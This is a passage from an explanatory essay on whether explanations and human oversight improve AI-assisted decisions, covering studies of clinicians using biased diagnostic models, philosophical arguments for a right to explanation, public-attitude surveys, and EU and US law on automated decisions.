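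An average can hide cases where explanations are useful, and for high-stakes decisions the most important case is when the AI has a serious fault. In 2023 Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations help in that case, with 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in the US. The participants read descriptions of patients with acute breathing failure, looked at chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Some of the AI advice came from models that were deliberately biased, for example to rate older patients as likely to have pneumonia. The explanations were heat maps showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model. Without AI, the participants were right 73% of the time.

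| Advice | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Normal model | +2.9 |
| Normal model with heat map | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 |
| Biased model with heat map | −9.1 |

The heat maps recovered only about two of the eleven points lost with the biased models, and that small gain may have been chance. Some maps highlighted parts of the body unrelated to the diagnosis, yet many participants still followed the advice. A hospital that relied on its doctors to notice a fault like this would have harmed patients, with or without explanations. But these were short online cases, and a doctor who used the same system every day might eventually notice the pattern.

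Heat maps are a weak kind of explanation, as Rudin's husky and flute showed. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) make a similar point in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* about radiologists, who need to know whether a diagnosis depends on medically relevant features, not which pixels affected it. They are interpretability researchers themselves and acknowledge a growing concern that much of their field's work has had little practical impact.

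Explanations seem to work better when they make an answer easier to check. In a 2023 study by Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues, people solving hard mazes relied less on wrong advice if the explanation let them verify the route quickly. Explanations did not have this benefit when checking them took as much effort as solving the maze. People apparently weigh the effort of checking against the risk of being wrong, and often decide checking isn't worth it.

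By this standard, a points-based score explains a loan refusal well, because a clerk can check whether Ana really missed a payment. The score is a much worse guide to whether she will repay, since the clerk can't use it to verify that prediction. Most high-stakes predictions have this problem, so readable models probably help reviewers correct the inputs more than the conclusions.

Readable models have also proved useful before deployment. The doctors who caught the asthma error were studying a model not yet in use and had time to discuss each rule, whereas Jabbour's participants had to judge one patient at a time. Evidence that explanations do little for busy reviewers is therefore a weak argument against Rudin, who mainly wants experts to be able to find faults before a model harms anyone.

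### Rules that require a human reviewer

Many governments respond to worries about AI by requiring a person to oversee it. In 2022 the public policy scholar Ben Green reviewed 41 such policies and argued that they fail in two ways. First, the evidence suggests that people cannot do the oversight the policies require, since they often fail to recognise which outputs are wrong. Second, the policies make it easier for governments to adopt flawed systems, because human oversight appears to solve the problem. If something then goes wrong, the agency and the developer can blame the official who approved the output.

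The Dutch childcare scandal fits the argument quite well, since the civil servants' checks neither protected the families nor led the tax authority to question the model. The AI Act's requirement that recruiters be able to overrule a hiring tool may fail in the same way. A company can meet it by providing a button and some training, and still sell a tool whose errors recruiters rarely notice.

Green would require an agency to show, before adopting an algorithm, that the algorithm suits the decision and that the proposed oversight works in practice. The public or its representatives would then have to approve it. This reverses the usual burden of proof, much as Wang and colleagues would for predictive systems. The requirement would also delay the adoption of useful tools, and a small town probably couldn't afford a good experiment of its own.

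Some people, however, can oversee AI and improve on its decisions. Bird-watchers improved on the AI by 17 percentage points, and a tenth of the judges Angelova and colleagues studied also improved on it. A flawed AI does not always make people decide worse than they would alone. But rules requiring "human oversight" treat careful and careless judges alike, and seldom require anyone to find out which judges are careful.

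### Giving people a different job

Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments in which researchers decided in advance which parts of a task people would do and which the AI would do. On average, these combinations beat both people alone and AI alone, with a *g* of 0.22, but the range was −0.42 to +0.87, so the result could easily be due to chance. The Swedish mammography trial, in which software decided how many radiologists read each image, is stronger evidence. The kidney system's referrals follow a similar idea but have not been tested with real reviewers.

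Deferral works only if the AI can identify the difficult cases and people decide those cases better than it does. Reviewers never see the errors it makes with high confidence. Referring low-confidence cases to a doctor would not have made Jabbour's biased models any safer if they still gave the other patients wrong diagnoses with high confidence.

Another option is to ask people for their own answer before they see the AI's. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues gave 199 people AI advice about choosing healthier ingredients for meals. Some had to decide first, others had to wait for the advice, and others got it only if they asked. People in these groups followed wrong advice less often than people who saw the advice and an explanation immediately, but they still followed wrong advice fairly often. They also disliked the designs that helped most, which matters to a hospital that wants its staff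 to keep using them.

Schemmer's participants also decided first, and then ignored an AI that was usually right. Deciding first makes people think, but it also gives them an answer to defend. It therefore works best where relying on the AI too much is a bigger danger than relying on it too little, and could do harm where the AI is much better than the staff. An employer needs to know which situation applies before choosing a design.

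Reviewers also need time, and Cigna's doctors reportedly spent almost none on their 300,000 rejections. An insurer whose doctors spend so little time is not really getting a human decision. Five minutes for each rejection would have taken about 25,000 hours, or a year's work for roughly a dozen doctors.

Buijsman would avoid creating jobs that consist mainly of checking an AI's answers. He thinks opaque systems can still support people in other ways, as long as the person makes the decision and can explain it without referring to the system. For example, software could search an applicant's file for relevant experience and leave the recruiter to judge it. This should keep the recruiter reading applications, but the decisions would be somewhat less accurate if the AI ranks applicants better than the recruiter does.

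Organisations can test these designs on their own staff. A hospital could show a score to doctors in a random half of cases, as the Wisconsin court did, and compare the errors. Ben-Michael and colleagues also show how to use such data to find the kinds of case where a recommendation helps. A court or hospital could also record each person's overrides and give more freedom to those who are usually right, but this would take many cases. If 60 of a doctor's 100 overrides turn out to be right, the doctor's true rate could be anywhere from about 50% to 70%, so the hospital could barely distinguish good judgement from chance.

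## Whether people are owed reasons even from an accurate system

A court or hospital can test whether its staff improve on an AI's advice, but such tests can't show whether the defendant or patient should also get an explanation. Suppose an opaque system made fewer mistakes than any alternative, treated every group fairly and passed honest audits. Some philosophers think the people it judged could still justifiably complain if nobody could explain its decisions to them.

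Many reasons for wanting explanations concern errors, so they don't apply to that imaginary case. For example, explanations can help people notice when a system gets worse. Buijsman describes a 2024 study by Spatola in which a chatbot helped people with reasoning puzzles. People who saw only its answers relied on it more than people who also saw explanations, and they kept relying on it after its accuracy dropped. But someone who wanted explanations only for this reason wouldn't need them from a system that stayed accurate. Other arguments for explanations are meant to apply even to such a system.

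### Planning and self-defence

*The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2022) starts with Kafka's novel *The Trial*, in which officials arrest and eventually execute a man without telling him the charge. He can't obey rules he doesn't know or answer an accusation he hasn't heard. Vredenburgh thinks opaque software can put people in a similar position. In Washington, D.C., teachers who lost their jobs because of scores from a complex, proprietary model couldn't find anyone to explain why.

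She calls what these people lack "informed self-advocacy". It means having a say in the rules, planning around them, and holding decision-makers to account when they get something wrong. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Some institutions have great power over people's lives, and people can't realistically avoid them.
2. These institutions are fair and legitimate only if people can plan around their rules and challenge their mistakes.
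3. People can do neither without knowing the rules and the reasons for them.
4. Institutions can explain these things at a tolerable cost.
5. So people have a right to an explanation.

None of the premises requires the institution to make many errors. If it made none, challenging mistakes would hardly matter, and the argument would depend mostly on people's need to plan. That need is still a serious consideration, because a lender that is right about every applicant may leave those it refuses with no idea how to qualify next year.

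Vredenburgh thinks people need different explanations for different purposes. To plan, they need to know what generally leads to success, such as what makes borrowers more likely to repay. To challenge a decision, they need to know the rule and why it is supposed to be a good one. Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder, was turned down for several jobs that required personality tests. A friend told him he had scored "red". His father, a retired lawyer, saw possible discrimination and filed a complaint, but most applicants would not have known that a red score was something to complain about.

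People can sometimes correct a system's mistakes if they know its general method, even without details of their own case. The Australian government once used software that spread each benefit claimant's yearly income evenly over the year. Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights and claimed benefits in the other 13, when she earned nothing. The software would treat her as earning A$1,000 in every fortnight and might send her a debt notice. Once campaigners publicised the method, people could correct such mistakes. However, the software followed a simple rule and was often wrong, so the case is weak evidence about accurate black boxes.

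The premise about cost is the most doubtful. Where a model is too complex to describe, Vredenburgh would accept a simpler model that imitates it. Rudin's objection applies, since an applicant could make changes based on the simpler model and be refused again. Vredenburgh agrees that false explanations are useless or harmful. When a high-stakes decision harms people or withholds something they are entitled to, she would forbid procedures so opaque that people can't learn how to meet the rules. She allows vaguer explanations when a system distributes benefits.

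She also wants institutions to provide free experts. When Indiana automated its welfare applications, people received refusals for "failure to cooperate" and no longer had a caseworker to ask which document or signature was missing. But agencies often automate to save caseworkers' wages.

### Power that the public can check

In *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, Lazar is concerned more with everyone who lives under the system than with the person refused. People have power, in his sense, when they can shape others' lives without others being able to do the same to them. For instance, the head of the company behind COMPAS can influence bail decisions in dozens of places by telling engineers which definition of fairness to use. Lazar thinks using such power well is not enough. The powerful must also follow proper procedures and have authority from the public,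 and the public must be able to tell that they do.

Lazar asks readers to imagine a state that uses its power for good ends but whose citizens can never find out whether it follows the rules. In another example, a town appoints 1,000 litter constables at random and keeps no record of their names. One of them tells a passer-by to pick up some litter. The town did appoint her, but she can't prove it, and he concludes that the town has failed to give her any authority.

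He also compares a community that relies on opaque systems to a man who bases every decision on his horoscope and happens to do well. The man is less in charge of his life than someone who makes the same choices and understands them. The comparison doesn't fit a well-tested system, because its success isn't luck. Someone who regularly takes the advice of a proven expert is arguably still in charge of her own life.

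Lazar requires less explanation than his argument might suggest. He thinks decision-makers owe explanations mainly to the political community, and can usually explain the system as a whole rather than each decision. The explanation should cover the rules, the data, whether the system treats like cases alike, whether a tiny change in the data would reverse a result, and who is responsible. If publishing this would help people cheat, elected representatives can receive it in private. An organisation could provide much of this for a black box, but a rejected applicant might still learn nothing about her own case.

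### A scan and a job application

Suppose software correctly finds cancer on a woman's scan, other software correctly rejects a man for a job because other applicants would do it better, and neither person gets reasons.

The woman loses little without an explanation, because she could not have changed her scan by planning ahead and a biopsy will soon check the result. She needs reasons when she chooses a treatment, but her doctor can base those on the biopsy and on trials of the treatments. Lazar says that opacity is easier to accept in medicine because researchers can measure accuracy in trials, patients have good grounds to trust their doctors, and doctors and patients want the same outcome. Buijsman cites the philosopher Chan, who argues that respect for a patient's dignity and autonomy requires doctors to be able to explain a diagnosis. That argument would be more persuasive if a surgeon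 proposed to operate based only on the software's result.

The man has a stronger complaint. He doesn't know whether to get more experience, take a course or look for different work. The employer wants to fill the post, not to help him. And since he never does the job, in practice nobody can know whether the rejection was correct.

Even so, neither argument clearly gives him a right to reasons specific to his case. Vredenburgh leaves open how far her argument extends into the job market, and thinks one employer's refusal usually matters less than a refusal of credit. Lazar says private companies typically act with the public's permission but not in its name, so his full standards may not apply to them. The man's claim becomes much stronger if most employers in his field use the same software, because one unexplained judgement could keep him out of his profession.

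Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that people have no such right in most cases and for most kinds of explanation. The man might benefit more from a second chance than from an explanation. Vredenburgh accepts part of this. She says an explanation can't help someone overturn a refusal of benefits if they can't appeal. And if only a few routes lead to a good job, creating more routes may help people more than explaining the rules for the existing ones.

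### When people invent their reasons

A common objection is that people often don't know why they decided something and make up reasons afterwards. A manager who dislikes an applicant's accent may sincerely believe the problem was a lack of experience. If we tolerate this from employers, it seems unfair to demand a true account of how software decides.

Lazar replies that an institution can explain a decision without knowing what anyone was thinking. It can show which procedure it followed, what evidence it used and whether it treated similar people alike. Buijsman adds that other people can assess a stated reason even if the person giving it is not very good at explaining the decision. If a manager says an applicant lacked experience, the applicant can check this against the job advertisement or the experience of the person hired. If the person hired had less experience, the stated reason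 is not good enough, whatever the manager was thinking.

This is a good reply, but it weakens the case for requiring a readable model. If a reason is useful because the employer has to stand by it, the employer could still use a black box, write down reasons for each rejection and defend them when challenged. Those reasons would be worthless only if the employer didn't stick to them.

### Explaining the decision instead of the AI

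Robbins would keep opaque systems out of decisions that need reasons. Buijsman thinks this goes too far, because a person can still explain the final decision if the AI supports it without supplying a verdict to approve. He prefers arrangements like these:

- **Sepsis.** Software suggests possible diagnoses and the tests that would do most to reduce the uncertainty. The doctor then makes the diagnosis from the test results.
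- **Breast screening.** One radiologist and an AI system read each mammogram independently. Either can flag a woman for follow-up, and further tests show whether she has cancer.
- **Health insurance.** Software pays the claims it scores highly. An employee assesses the others without AI advice, so a person can explain every refusal.

The insurance example works because customers don't ask for reasons when they get paid. But the software still determines who has to wait, and human checks did not protect the Dutch parents whom a model had flagged as suspicious. Buijsman's insurer tells its employees that the claims are complicated rather than suspicious, which should help. Even so, if the software sent one group's claims to employees more often than another's, that group would face longer delays that nobody could explain. An auditor could find this by comparing groups, but not by reading the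 reasons for individual refusals.

Buijsman's requirement is not absolute. He accepts that if an opaque system leads to better results, even after allowing for human mistakes in using it, nobody can object to it on the basis of results. The remaining objections would concern values such as autonomy. He thinks these values give a strong reason to look for another arrangement, but do not justify a total ban.

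The extra work and mistakes under such an arrangement depend largely on how often the software approves a request. Suppose an insurer receives 100,000 claims a year and an employee needs 20 minutes for each. If software pays 70,000 of them, employees spend 10,000 hours on the rest, instead of about 33,000 hours on all of them. Full automation would save those 10,000 hours, about five people's work for a year. If the software would have been wrong on 6% of the remaining claims and the employees are wrong on 8%, the insurer also makes 600 more mistakes a year so that it can give reasons.

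An employer would save much less time with software that could only accept applicants. If 1,000 people applied for ten jobs, recruiters would still have to reject 990 of them, which would take more than 80 hours at five minutes each.

### What the public prefers

*Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) describes two citizens' juries, held in Manchester and Coventry in February 2019, that considered whether AI should explain its decisions even if that made it less accurate. Each jury had 18 members, broadly representative of the English population, who heard from experts and debated for five days. Jurors chose between three imaginary systems for each of four tasks. In the criminal justice task, the system would decide which offenders should be offered rehabilitation instead of going to court.

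| Share of the 36 jurors choosing each system | Stroke diagnosis | Kidney matching | Recruitment | Criminal justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less accurate than a human expert, full explanation | 0% | 3% | 19% | 42% |
| As accurate as an expert, partial explanation | 14% | 6% | 56% | 36% |
| More accurate than an expert, no explanation | 86% | 92% | 25% | 22% |

In the medical cases, jurors cared most about saving lives and not wasting kidneys. One group compared a transplant to a lottery: "When you win the lottery you just need to know that you won". For recruitment, they wanted applicants to learn how to improve, and they didn't think there was necessarily one best person for a job. But only a fifth of them would accept a system that performed worse than a human expert in order to get a full explanation. HeRC's *Citizens Juries on Explainable AI* reports that most jurors saw no general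 need to explain automated decisions in situations where people would not usually explain their own.

Some jurors may have voted as they did on criminal justice because they didn't believe the accuracy figures, not because they valued reasons for their own sake. Some doubted that AI could predict reoffending at all, and others worried about biased data. The medical systems were discussed by a kidney patient and a stroke charity worker, but the others by recruiters and criminal justice experts, so jurors heard less from the people those other systems would judge.

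*Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 people in the US and Britain. In samples representative of each country, people rated the importance of explainable AI at about 3.7 out of 5 across about 20 uses. Ratings were about 1.5 points higher for high-stakes uses than for low-stakes ones, and were also higher when the AI distributed something scarce. Ratings did not differ significantly between AI that decided and AI that only recommended, which fits Buijsman's view that a recommendation can raise the same problem as a decision.

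One of the studies comes close to testing whether people want reasons even from an accurate system. In it, 261 Americans rated the importance of explanations for systems with accuracy between 60% and 90%. Their ratings fell slightly as accuracy rose, but were still well above "moderately important" at 90%.

When Nussberger and colleagues made people choose between accuracy and explainability, people leaned towards accuracy, and slightly more so when the stakes were high or resources were scarce. In the largest study, 1,344 Americans moved a slider between an AI that was completely accurate but not at all explainable and one that was completely explainable but not at all accurate. The average answer was only about a quarter of a standard deviation from the middle, which is surprisingly close given that an AI that is never accurate is useless. Some people may have found the question too artificial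 to take literally.

The juries and the slider studies seem to disagree about high-stakes decisions outside medicine. The juries are probably the better guide on these decisions, because jurors had days to discuss particular uses and a realistic middle option, but there were only 36 jurors. Both sets of results date from before chatbots became widespread in late 2022, and opinions may have changed since.

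### What the law requires

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, allows fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. The person can then usually ask for human review and contest the decision. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian employees in Brussels, warns that the European Commission wants to replace this general ban with looser rules. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), an early compromise text from national governments seemed to drop that change. The governments agreed on a negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), but they must still reach a deal with the European Parliament, so the existing Article 22 remains in force.

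Lawyers long disagreed about whether the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation. As van der Veer and colleagues point out, the regulation mentions one only in a recital, an introductory passage that isn't binding. The binding text entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice have greatly strengthened this entitlement.

The first, a 2023 ruling on the German credit agency SCHUFA, held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision. This matters for explanations because the agency knows how it calculated the score, while a bank using the score may know only the result. If the law had treated only the bank's refusal as the decision, the applicant might have had nobody to ask for an explanation.

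In February 2025 the court ruled on the case of an Austrian customer who was refused a €10-a-month phone contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. She was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Telling her how different data would have changed the result might be enough, but sending her a complicated formula would not. A company that claims a trade secret must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

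Under Article 86 of the AI Act, someone seriously affected by a decision based on a high-risk system's output can ask the organisation using the system what role the AI played and what the main elements of the decision were. This applies even if a person makes the final decision. In the US, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give specific reasons for refusing credit, however they reached the decision. Saying that the applicant's score was too low isn't enough. But a lender doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" can be a sufficient reason.

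Ana, the loan applicant with a missed payment and debts of 45% of her income, would therefore get different explanations under different laws:

| Law | When it applies | What would probably satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| US credit law | Any refusal of credit | "Recent missed payment" and "debts compared with income" |
| GDPR | An automated refusal, or a score on which the lender relies heavily | Which facts counted and how, for example that debts of 40% would have got her the loan |
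| AI Act | A decision based on a high-risk system's output | How the lender used the score, and its main grounds for refusing her |

The American notice could help Ana spot a wrong record, but the European court's version is more useful for planning. The AI Act comes closest to Buijsman's view, since a lender could explain its decision without explaining every step inside the software. None of the three clearly requires a lender to justify its rules, though Vredenburgh thinks people need that justification to challenge them.

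Article 86 covers the Act's list of high-risk uses, including hiring and credit, but not AI that is high-risk only because it is part of a medical device, so the man rejected for a job could use it and the woman with the scan generally could not. But until the postponed duties on makers of hiring software begin, an employer may not know enough about its software to give him a useful answer.
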